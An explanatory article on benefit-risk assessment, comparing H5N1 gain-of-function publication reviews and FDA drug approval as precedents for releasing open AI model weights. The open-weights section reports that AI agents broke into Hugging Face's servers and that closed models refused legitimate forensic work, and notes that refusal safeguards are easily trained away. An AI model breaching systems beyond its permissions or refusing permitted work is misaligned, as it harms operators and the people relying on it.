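# Gain-of-function reviews and drug benefit-risk assessment as precedents for releasing AI model weights

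## What a benefit-risk assessment is, and what an open-weight release decides

A benefit-risk assessment is a structured judgement of whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, with the uncertainty in both stated. Governments make such judgements in many fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs benefits against risks before it lets a company sell a new medicine, and US science agencies have argued for more than a decade over whether to fund experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Since about 2019, researchers and officials have cited one or the other as a precedent for deciding whether a developer should publish the trained parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its "weights", so that anyone can download and run it.

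### Probability times consequence

The core of the calculation is multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. In an invented example, experts estimate that a research programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a deadly epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill a million people. The expected harm is therefore 10 deaths a year. If the programme also leads to better vaccines that save 50 lives a year, the benefit is five times the harm, and on these figures the programme should go ahead.

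Now suppose the experts disagree about the probability, with estimates ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The expected deaths then range from 1 to 1,000 a year. The benefit is fifty times the harm at the lowest estimate and one-twentieth of the harm at the highest. The harm exceeds the benefit once the probability rises above 1 in 20,000, which is well inside the experts' range.

An assessor should weight each estimate by its chance of being right, because picking a figure in the middle gives the wrong answer. One who gives the 1-in-a-million estimate a 90% chance of being right, and the 1-in-1,000 estimate a 10% chance, should expect about 101 deaths a year (0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 1,000), which is twice the benefit. The expected deaths outweigh the benefit whenever the assessor gives the pessimistic estimate more than roughly a 5% chance. Doubling the benefit to 100 lives raises that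 threshold only to about 10%, whereas containment that cuts the chance of an accident tenfold on everybody's estimate raises it to about 50%. The exercise can therefore be useful even when the estimates range widely, since it still shows which disagreement matters and which safeguards are worth adding, but the calculation alone cannot settle whether the programme is justified.

Estimates of laboratory accident risk can easily span ranges this wide. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents, and that some researchers doubt a risk-benefit assessment can reliably settle whether such work is worthwhile. They cite missing data, reliance on guesses about future events, and the subjectivity of risk tolerance. Other researchers reply that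 assessors in other scientific fields routinely work with incomplete data. Even perfect data would not remove the subjectivity of risk tolerance, because two people can accept the same probabilities and still disagree on whether a tiny chance of a million deaths is as bad as ten certain deaths.

Regulators therefore treat the arithmetic as an aid. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, defines the assessment as "an informed judgment" as to whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, given the uncertainties in both and the available ways of managing the risks. Because risk management is part of the judgment, a regulator can change the balance by attaching conditions.

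### Open weights

The AI model behind a chatbot is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the company that trained it.

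An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People in the field call a model "closed" if its developer keeps it entirely private, offers it only through a chat application or an interface for programmers (an API), or lets customers retrain it only on the developer's own servers. An open-weight model need not be open source, a term that normally implies permissive licences. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training code and data private, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence terms.

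A published model cannot be recalled because every download is a complete, working copy. The developer can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove the file, which will deter casual users, but a motivated person can get it from someone who saved or re-hosted it. Restricting who may download the model does not help much either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as proof that such restrictions are difficult to enforce. The provider of a closed model can replace a flawed version for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

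Anyone with a model's weights can also train away its refusals of dangerous requests. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports tests of several open-weight models, whose safeguards were cheap and close to trivial to remove and whose capabilities were comparable to those of frontier systems. Steph Guerra, who leads this work at RAND, added that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to a biological attack.

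The features that worry biosecurity specialists also produce the benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on confidential records without sending them to anyone. Developers can adapt one to a minority language that no large company serves, and researchers can study its internals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because closed models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and refused to help, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Kapoor and colleagues also cite the more diffuse benefits of greater competition, more outside scrutiny, and a wider group of people deciding how models should behave.

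Releasing a model's weights therefore decides all at once who may use the model, for which purposes, with which refusals in place, and whether anyone monitors its use. The provider of a closed model can decide each of these separately and change its mind later. The release does not decide whether the model exists or whether the public can use it, since the developer could offer the same model through an API. A fair assessment would therefore count only what people can do with the weights that they could not do otherwise. It would not credit translation in general to the open release, because a hosted chatbot can translate a letter as well as a downloaded one.

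### Marginal risk and the baseline

Applying the same discipline to harms gives the concept of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Its size depends on the baseline the assessor compares against, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one. The baseline could be the world as it stands, with web search and every model already published, or a hypothetical world in which the developer offers the model only through an API.

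The choice of baseline can decide the argument. By 2024 researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. This finding shows little added risk if the baseline is the internet, which already held the information. It shows more if the baseline is a closed model that reliably refuses the question, although Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models do. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person and the guardrails were easy to remove. These judgments date from early 2024 and concern much weaker models, so the reasoning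 holds up better than the conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues point out that marginal risk has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 10%, the total reaches about 2.6 times its original level, though no single increase looks alarming.

One of the few explicit numbers in this debate comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author guesses that openly released models good enough to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the author puts at about 30 million deaths. If all the expected deaths came from pandemics of that size, the guess would imply an extra chance of about 1 in 300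 each year. The guess is relative to a world that has no such open models and where closed models have high-quality safeguards against this use. If those safeguards sometimes fail, some of the deaths would happen anyway, so open release would cause fewer additional deaths. This is one person's judgement, and the author also thinks open weights reduce some larger dangers from far more powerful future systems, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. In the author's view, effects on those dangers could easily outweigh the rest.

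Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not provide a way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, and it leaves out what is lost by not releasing. Regulators and funders in other fields have had to weigh benefits against risks, which is a large part of why people look to them for precedents.

### Two precedents

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the policy debate concerns potential pandemic pathogens, those judged likely to spread widely among humans and cause serious disease. The debate intensified in 2011 over two H5N1 bird flu projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Supporters argue that viruses mutate constantly, and that learning how they might become transmissible helps scientists design vaccines and watch for outbreaks.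 Critics answer that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic and that safer methods could deliver much of the benefit. The US government paused funding for some of this work in October 2014 and commissioned a formal assessment, then introduced case-by-case review in 2017. In 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), it prohibited federal support for a defined category of dangerous gain-of-function research.

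AI researchers took an interest in this history in 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back its full weights for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, argued that AI researchers did not need to start from scratch, since the life sciences, nuclear research and cryptography had long discussed when to publish dangerous results. Experimental results and model weights are both information that is easy to copy and impossible to withdraw once released. In both cases the worst feared harm is improbable but very large, and it would fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision. But the Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* cautions that the fields with more experience have not entirely solved the problem either.

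Drug approval is a more settled practice than gain-of-function review. Under US law, a company may not market a new drug until the FDA finds it safe and effective for the uses on its label, and the company must show effectiveness with "substantial evidence". Since every drug can have adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA makes this judgment for a particular disease and patient group, called an indication, so the same drug can be acceptable for people with advanced cancer but not for people with headaches.

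The psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress in 2023 to create an FDA-like regime for AI, "balancing risks and benefit". Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) describes the FDA's distinctive approach as approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the product may go ahead. Part of the appeal is that companies have a strong reason to comply. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug makers cannot reach the market without approval, while large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing AI models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump cancelled the planned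 order on AI security an hour before he was due to sign it, and the draft had left developers' compliance voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying the FDA's approach would work badly for frontier AI, partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is.

### Six questions

Pathogen research, medicines and model weights differ in too many ways to say in general whether the analogy holds. Six narrower questions are easier to answer.

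1. What triggers a review? A new drug is an identifiable molecule, and its maker has to register it before testing it on people. With experiments and AI models, somebody has to draw a line between the ordinary and the dangerous, and people argue about which side a given case falls on.

2. Who weighs? Crootof lists the candidates: the researchers themselves, their institution, an independent board, a government, an international body. For drugs it is a regulator with a legal veto, and for US pathogen research it has mostly been the agency that pays. The company that trained a model usually decides for itself whether to publish the weights.

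3. Against what baseline? The FDA compares a drug with the other treatments available for the same condition, and tolerates less risk where good ones exist. Critics of gain-of-function research want the comparison to be with safer experiments that answer the same question.

4. On what evidence? Drug companies run clinical trials and submit the results. No one can run a trial of a pandemic. Guerra says much the same about AI and biological weapons: testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so her team and others rely on snapshots of parts of the path.

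5. What options lie between yes and no? The FDA can require warnings on the label, restrict distribution, narrow the indication or order further studies. OpenAI improvised something similar with GPT-2. It published a small version in February 2019 and a larger one in May, and shared the two largest with selected partners before the full public release.

6. Can the decision-maker revise the decision? The FDA can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market when new evidence comes in. A research funder can stop paying, though it cannot unpublish a result. A developer that has published weights can decline to publish the next set.

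## The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012 and the decision to publish

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but kills many of those it does infect. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower, because people with mild infections do not go to hospital. Others defended estimates of 30% to 80%. Most patients had probably caught the virus from birds, and nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread easily from person to person, as seasonal flu does.

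The two projects behind the 2011 debate, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found part of the answer. In each, researchers altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had worked with less virulent strains, submitted its paper to *Nature*. Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts, and alarmed headlines followed.

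### The advice to leave out the methods

The White House's National Security Staff raised biosecurity concerns about the manuscripts with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. This sequence comes from *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an account by a retired judge who sat on the board. The NSABB, a panel of outside experts, had no legal power to stop or change the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2005 it had reviewed manuscripts on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and recommended open publication.

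This time the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the recommendation on 20 December. HHS agreed with it and sent it to the authors and editors as a non-binding request.

The argument for redaction was that the papers' benefit and danger lay mostly in different parts. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals so that they could prepare, while an attacker would need the instructions. Redaction keeps most of the benefit and removes much of the risk if the finding can be separated from the instructions.

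But some of the benefit also lay in the details. NIH acknowledged that people who monitor flu viruses could use them, and promised a mechanism that would give secure access to those with a legitimate need. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the missing material with all responsible scientists who requested it for their work, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The December advice therefore depended on an access system that did not yet exist.

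### The pause and the Geneva meeting

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They defended their work as safe and important, and said the pause would allow time for discussion. The pause lasted a year. No government had ordered it, and it held because the field was small and nearly all the leading groups had signed.

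The World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports that they agreed publishing the full papers later would be better for public health than publishing partial versions sooner. They had considered restricted sharing and judged it impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of the experiments, saw little to gain from restriction because many flu researchers had already seen the manuscripts. He wanted strict safety rules and oversight for the research itself.

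The meeting did not settle the matter. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had paid for the work, did not support full publication. Flu researchers were best placed to judge what the details were worth for surveillance, but they also had the most to lose from a precedent for censoring flu research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the risks of publication than about its benefits.

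At a public discussion on 29 February, Fouchier gave new details about his virus, explaining that it was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, though it could kill animals given high doses directly. CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* reported that this puzzled people who remembered the earlier descriptions.

### The reversal

HHS reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March to review revised versions of both papers. The members questioned Kawaoka and Fouchier, heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, provided that it was clarified further and included no additional information that would help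 someone make a highly lethal virus that spreads through the air among mammals.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the majority changed its mind. The majority judged that neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. New field data suggested that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information, which would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on. It noted that both research groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

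The six dissenters on Fouchier's paper thought his modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the parent strain, which is known to be highly lethal in humans, and that the paper gave enough information for misuse in the near term. They also doubted that the findings would do much for surveillance. Viruses in nature might not evolve the way Fouchier's had in the laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. And the existing surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus quickly enough to stop it spreading.

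The disagreement about danger was therefore partly a factual one about how harmful a particular virus was, which better data might have resolved. The disagreement about benefit was about whether health agencies would act on the information, and that is harder to establish from a manuscript.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH that its staff had designed the agenda to produce the result. He also objected that no disinterested expert had reviewed whether people with limited skills could now repeat the experiments. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, replied that the board's members were themselves impartial experts and had discussed this at length. She said Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when NIH sent it round, and had himself presented some of the arguments he said were missing. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted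 the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes the exchange (Osterholm's own centre publishes the outlet). Patterson's answer on the agenda seems adequate, but her answer on outside expertise seems weaker, because the board split on the central question of how much skill a misuser would need. Outsiders cannot check the security briefing, which Osterholm called "useless" and others reportedly found thorough.

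NIH director Francis Collins and HHS secretary Kathleen Sebelius accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

Ken Berns, another member of the board, gave Holtcamp a blunter explanation for the reversal. He said there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The official findings describe creating such a mechanism as an urgent task for the future, but do not list its absence among the reasons for publishing. However, when the board asked about progress at the March meeting, officials said they had not yet found a mechanism, according to the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (November 2012).

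In December the board could compare full publication with a redacted paper plus secure sharing of the omitted details. By March the realistic alternative was a redacted paper with no organised way for health agencies to obtain the rest. This made full publication look more valuable, even if the danger stayed the same. It cannot fully explain the votes, because it applied equally to both papers and six members still accepted one and rejected the other. But it probably changed some votes, and Berns evidently thought so.

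Part of the difficulty was legal. Since 1985, US policy under the presidential directive NSDD-189 has been that the results of fundamental research are either classified or free to publish. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes classification as unworkable for the H5N1 papers because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The article identifies export-control rules as the only legal route to redaction. The United States also could not classify Fouchier's research because it was Dutch.

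Sharing the details only with approved recipients would also have been difficult in practice. The scientists and officials who might use them worked in many countries, including poorer ones where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. A list short enough to protect the details would have left out people the information was meant to help. Someone would also have had to vet the applicants and take responsibility for any leak.

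The Dutch government did have a legal instrument, European export-control law, which Ehrlich writes that it invoked before the March review. The law requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology out of the European Union, and the Dutch authorities held that it covered the technical content of Fouchier's manuscript, which he wanted to send to an American journal. Fouchier argued that his work was basic science, which the rules exempt. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. Erasmus contested the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

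The Dutch case shows that a government could have had a veto over publication, at least in principle. It does little to show that redaction would have worked, because an export licence controls whether the manuscript leaves the country. It provides no way to share the sensitive parts with foreign laboratories that need them.

### What the board weighed

For each paper, the board's members asked what harm someone could do with the information, how soon, and how the public might misunderstand it. They asked matching questions about the benefits to health, agriculture and science. They could recommend publishing, changing the content, delaying, limiting distribution or not publishing at all. If someone with little skill could soon use the information to cause severe harm to large populations, and no effective countermeasures existed, then under the procedure they were to stop the assessment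 early and recommend against publishing, whatever the benefits.

The published findings do not estimate how likely misuse was, how many deaths to expect from it, or how many lives better surveillance was likely to save. In November 2012 the board concluded that assessments of this kind depend on "informed but subjective judgments", and cited the 12–6 vote as evidence. Numbers might not have helped much, given how little anyone knew about the intentions and abilities of potential attackers. But without them it is difficult to tell how far apart the two sides were, or what evidence would have changed the six dissenting votes.

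The emphasis on near-term misuse is a more serious weakness. A published paper stays public, while the skill and equipment needed to use it become easier to obtain every year. Information that only a few laboratories could exploit in 2012 might be usable by many more people a decade later. The board's November report advised reviewers to consider the spread of technology, but it still listed a near-term risk of harm as one of four features that would justify restricting a paper. The others were a more dangerous virus, inadequate countermeasures, and misuse that would need little further information or skill.

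The board also gave accidents much less attention than deliberate attack, because it had been asked whether to communicate results that already existed. It noted that the two laboratories had good safety practices, and advised a review of the safety rules for viruses with greatly altered properties. But publication also encourages other laboratories to repeat and extend the work, and some of them may be less careful. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried about this but treated it as secondary, at least at first.

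The board's advice also came too late to prevent the viruses from being made, or to steer the groups toward a safer experiment that might have answered the same question. Ebright believed that the groups should never have done the experiments. The laboratories had already run the risk of an accident during the original work, so the board did not have to weigh that risk against the benefits of publishing. An assessment before the work began would have had to count it in full.

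The choice of participants is also open to criticism. Fauci sat on the board as a non-voting government member and took part in the March debate. Ehrlich thought that an agency that has funded research has a stake in seeing it published, and proposed an independent presidential commission with a limited role for the funder. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board's credibility, because members could not correct leaks and false reports without breaking confidentiality. The public, which would have borne most of the risk of an outbreak, saw only the recommendations and a summary of the reasons.

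### Why the review came so late

Ehrlich thought the funders should have identified the two projects long before there were manuscripts. The experiments clearly fell within categories that the National Research Council had marked for special scrutiny in 2004, and the NSABB in 2007. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that by late 2011 the government had still not officially responded to the 2007 proposal. So the papers reached the journals without anyone having been required to plan for what would happen if the experiments succeeded.

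The journals were poorly placed to catch the problem. Holtcamp reports a survey of 400 life-science journals in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on research that could be misused. An editor also has few options once a manuscript is finished, because colleagues may already have copies and the authors have spent years on the work. If the work is reviewed earlier, a funder can ask for a different experiment or a publication plan agreed in advance.

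The US government issued such a policy on 29 March 2012, during the board's meeting. It covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded or were considering funding, and identify any that involved one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and could produce one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. If a project met the definition, the agency would assess its risks and benefits and agree a plan to reduce the risks. If no plan could reduce them enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or refuse to fund it.

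Epstein concludes that this policy would have caught the H5N1 projects at the proposal stage but would not necessarily have stopped them. The policy held research that could start a pandemic to no higher standard than research with much smaller possible consequences, and it did not cover privately funded research. It also offered redaction as a fallback while officials were still looking for a way to make it work.

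Early screening appears to place little burden on researchers. Holtcamp cites one team that went through 3,444 NIH progress summaries and flagged 2.9% as having potential for misuse. Another team flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations as possibly of concern, and on closer review found none whose results could readily be used to harm the public. A light first check would therefore spare almost all researchers further review, though these figures do not show how often it would miss a dangerous project.

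Papers reviewed at the point of publication have continued to be published. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the 1918 flu reconstruction, the H5N1 papers, similar work on another bird flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox, and in each case the editors or advisers decided in favour of publishing. Perhaps every one of those papers deserved it, but the H5N1 case suggests another explanation. Once a paper reaches this stage, refusing is so awkward legally and practically that only an extreme danger would justify it.

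HHS went further in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause. It began requiring department-level approval, in addition to the funding agency's, for proposals to make highly lethal H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Applicants had to show, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question. The wider funding pause of October 2014 followed a series of safety lapses at government laboratories.

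## The 2014–2016 US risk and benefit assessment of gain-of-function research

The safety lapses of summer 2014 concerned anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. None of them happened during a gain-of-function experiment, but they made people ask what would happen if a laboratory made similar mistakes with a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research and asked the NSABB how to judge its risks and benefits. A contractor carried out a long study comparing modified viruses with natural ones before the board finished its recommendations in May 2016.

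### What the pause covered

The government withheld new funding from projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Scientists could still test natural strains if the tests were unlikely to enhance the virus. The government also asked scientists to voluntarily suspend existing projects of this kind, whoever funded them.

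Because the rule depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, researchers could not always tell whether it applied to them. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the contractor, told the board in May 2016 that many had stopped work for fear that it might apply. Samuel Stanley, who by then chaired the board, thought the uncertainty had spread well beyond the researchers directly affected and may have put some young scientists off the field. Neither man gave figures, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), but a vaguely defined pause probably stops more research than intended.

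NIH commissioned two studies for the board: the risk and benefit assessment by Gryphon, and an ethical analysis by Michael Selgelid of Monash University. Gryphon's contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held two public symposia. NIH managed the whole process, although it had funded the H5N1 experiments that started the controversy. Hiring outsiders partly answers Ehrlich's objection that a funder has a stake in the research it reviews, but NIH staff still supervised the contractors.

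### What the board asked for

The board unanimously approved its instructions for the assessment on 5 May 2015. NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) lists the viruses to study: seasonal flu, two bird flu viruses, and the SARS and MERS viruses. It also lists five kinds of change an experiment might produce: faster growth, more severe disease, easier spread among mammals, evasion of immunity, and resistance to drugs or other countermeasures.

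The board wanted the contractor to assess risks well beyond laboratory accidents, including theft and terrorism, misuse of published results, the spread of gain-of-function research to less careful laboratories, harm to farm animals, economic costs and the loss of public trust in science. The contractor was also to assess benefits to scientific knowledge, disease surveillance, drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests, policy decisions and the economy. It had to compare each type of experiment with safer alternatives and examine the risks and benefits of not doing the work at all. It was not to leave out a question because the data were poor.

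For each benefit, the board asked how probable it was, how large it would be and how soon it would arrive. It accepted that risks and benefits might not always be comparable in the same terms, but asked for an effort to express them that way when possible. For example, it suggested that if an experiment would speed up a vaccine, the contractor might model the effect on public health. These requests come close to a full calculation of expected harm and expected benefit, but Gryphon supplied mostly ratios for the harms and descriptions for the benefits.

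### Why the study measured changes in risk

Gryphon worked for eight months and published a draft of about a thousand pages in December 2015. Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, summarised it for the board the following month. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the company's quantitative analysis of laboratory accidents, semi-quantitative analysis of deliberate misuse, and assessment of benefits.

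The accident analysis treats risk as a product of three quantities:

risk = (chance that an accident infects someone) × (chance that the outbreak escapes local control) × (harm if it does)

Gryphon modeled accidents with fault trees, which are diagrams of how equipment failures and human errors can combine to let a virus out. It modeled early spread with a branching process, which simulates each infected person passing the virus to some number of others and counts how often the chain of infection dies out before it grows beyond the control of public health measures. It modeled a global outbreak by tracking how many people were susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Gryphon interviewed laboratory staff to fill gaps in the literature, such as how often researchers do a particular kind of experiment and how much virus they handle. It then ran repeated simulations using ranges of these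 inputs.

The accident rate was the weakest part of the calculation because nobody had collected enough reports of laboratory accidents to estimate it. Gryphon therefore could not confidently calculate how many deaths to expect from a year of research. But it could compare the risk of the same accident with a modified strain and with a "wild-type" strain, meaning one found in nature. If the accident is equally likely with both, its unknown probability cancels out of the ratio of the two risks. For example, if a modification doubles the chance of escape and triples the harm, the modified strain is six times as risky as the natural one, whether accidents infect someone once a year or once a century.

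The cancellation is a reasonable approximation because, among the traits Gryphon studied, only faster growth beyond natural levels significantly changed the chance of a dangerous laboratory infection. Casagrande doubted that researchers had much need for that trait. Natural strains were a useful baseline because many of the proposed alternatives to gain-of-function experiments use them, so the ratio gives some indication of how much risk a funder would avoid by paying for the alternative.

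But a ratio does not show whether the risk is large. If research on a natural strain causes one expected death in a million years, a sixfold increase hardly matters. If it causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, a 10% increase adds 100 a year. In NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), which a working group drafted and the full board adopted with small changes, the group praised Gryphon's study overall but found that the lack of comprehensive baseline estimates made the accident risks hard to interpret.

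The ratio also depends on which natural strain goes in the denominator. For pandemic flu, Gryphon chose the 1918 virus, on the grounds that it represents the maximum known risk from flu and that governments already allow research on it. In a hypothetical example, a modified strain scores 120 on a risk scale, the 1918 strain scores 100, and a milder pandemic strain scores 10. The modified strain is then 1.2 times as risky as the 1918 strain and 12 times as risky as the milder one. The working group warned that a high-risk comparator may hide significant dangers and a low-risk one may exaggerate them.

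Gryphon attempted some absolute estimates. Critics disputed its figures, including Klotz (2015) in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Klotz also complained that the public had less than a month to comment before the board met.

### Which experiments raised the risk of an accidental pandemic

Gryphon found that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic.

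Gryphon set the chance of the initial infection at 1 for seasonal flu, assuming that researchers work at biosafety level 2, the second of four standard containment levels. At the stricter level 3, the chance was 0.10 for pandemic flu (range 0.07 to 0.15), 0.03 for the SARS virus and 0.01 for the MERS virus. For bird flu it was 0.43 (range 0.21 to 0.90), but most of those infections would be in birds. Casagrande suggested that moving modified seasonal flu strains to level 3 might offset the extra risk they pose, mostly because staff there have additional respiratory protection.

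Gryphon's main finding about modified flu was that a strain that was as transmissible as a pandemic virus and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would carry less total risk than the 1918 virus.

Transmissibility mattered most for viruses that do not already spread well between people. An outbreak tends to die out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Natural bird flu strains are below that threshold in humans. Gryphon found that modifying a strain to exceed it greatly increases the chance that an outbreak escapes local control, unless communities sustain strong measures such as social distancing. It found that no other change to bird flu raised the risk.

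The natural SARS and MERS viruses had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic, because they did not spread well enough and public health measures were effective against them. Most people infected with either virus infect nobody else, so even a sick laboratory worker who mixed with the public would usually not start an outbreak. Greater transmissibility would raise the risk significantly, though not above that of the 1918 strain. These findings do not cover the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, which was unknown at the time.

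For seasonal flu, the changes that raised the risk most were greater transmissibility, greater virulence and evasion of immunity. Gryphon found risk only in strains that had not circulated recently, and could not determine whether a laboratory-caused epidemic would add to the annual toll of up to 500,000 deaths worldwide or partly replace it. For pandemic flu, only resistance to antiviral drugs significantly raised the risk, and only in richer countries with large stockpiles of those drugs. The working group attributed the finding of only one such change to the use of 1918 flu as the comparator.

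The working group regarded increases of five- to tenfold or more as substantial, and thought that twofold changes probably fell within the uncertainty of the data. Gryphon found that making seasonal flu more transmissible than its most contagious strains could nearly double its chance of escaping local control. By the working group's standard, that result taken alone could be noise.

A more basic limit is that Gryphon could calculate what would happen if a virus spread among people at a given rate, but nobody can convert results from ferrets into that rate. Casagrande told the board that it was unknown whether the transmissibility already seen in ferrets would make a strain dangerous to people. So the study can rank traits by how dangerous they would be, but it cannot establish that a given experiment would produce them.

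### Deliberate misuse

Gryphon reviewed past attacks and security breaches and concluded that the plausible threats to a laboratory came mainly from insiders. The working group read the study as finding that outsiders acting alone have little chance of causing harm if the existing security rules work as intended. The course of an outbreak depends little on whether an accident or a criminal started it, so the same pathogen traits raised the risk in both analyses.

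The initial infection is much more likely to spread if someone secretly infects a member of the public than if a laboratory worker falls ill after an accident. The worker is likely to be under health surveillance, and the employer has procedures for isolating staff.

Gryphon could not estimate how often such an act would occur, so it calculated how often one would have to occur to match the risk from accidents. Given the historical rate of laboratory infections, the answer was only once every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande thought that broadly similar thefts had happened often enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety. Calculating a threshold is a sensible way to handle a missing probability, because readers who disagree about how common such acts are can still use it. But the threshold is uncertain because the accident figures behind it are uncertain.

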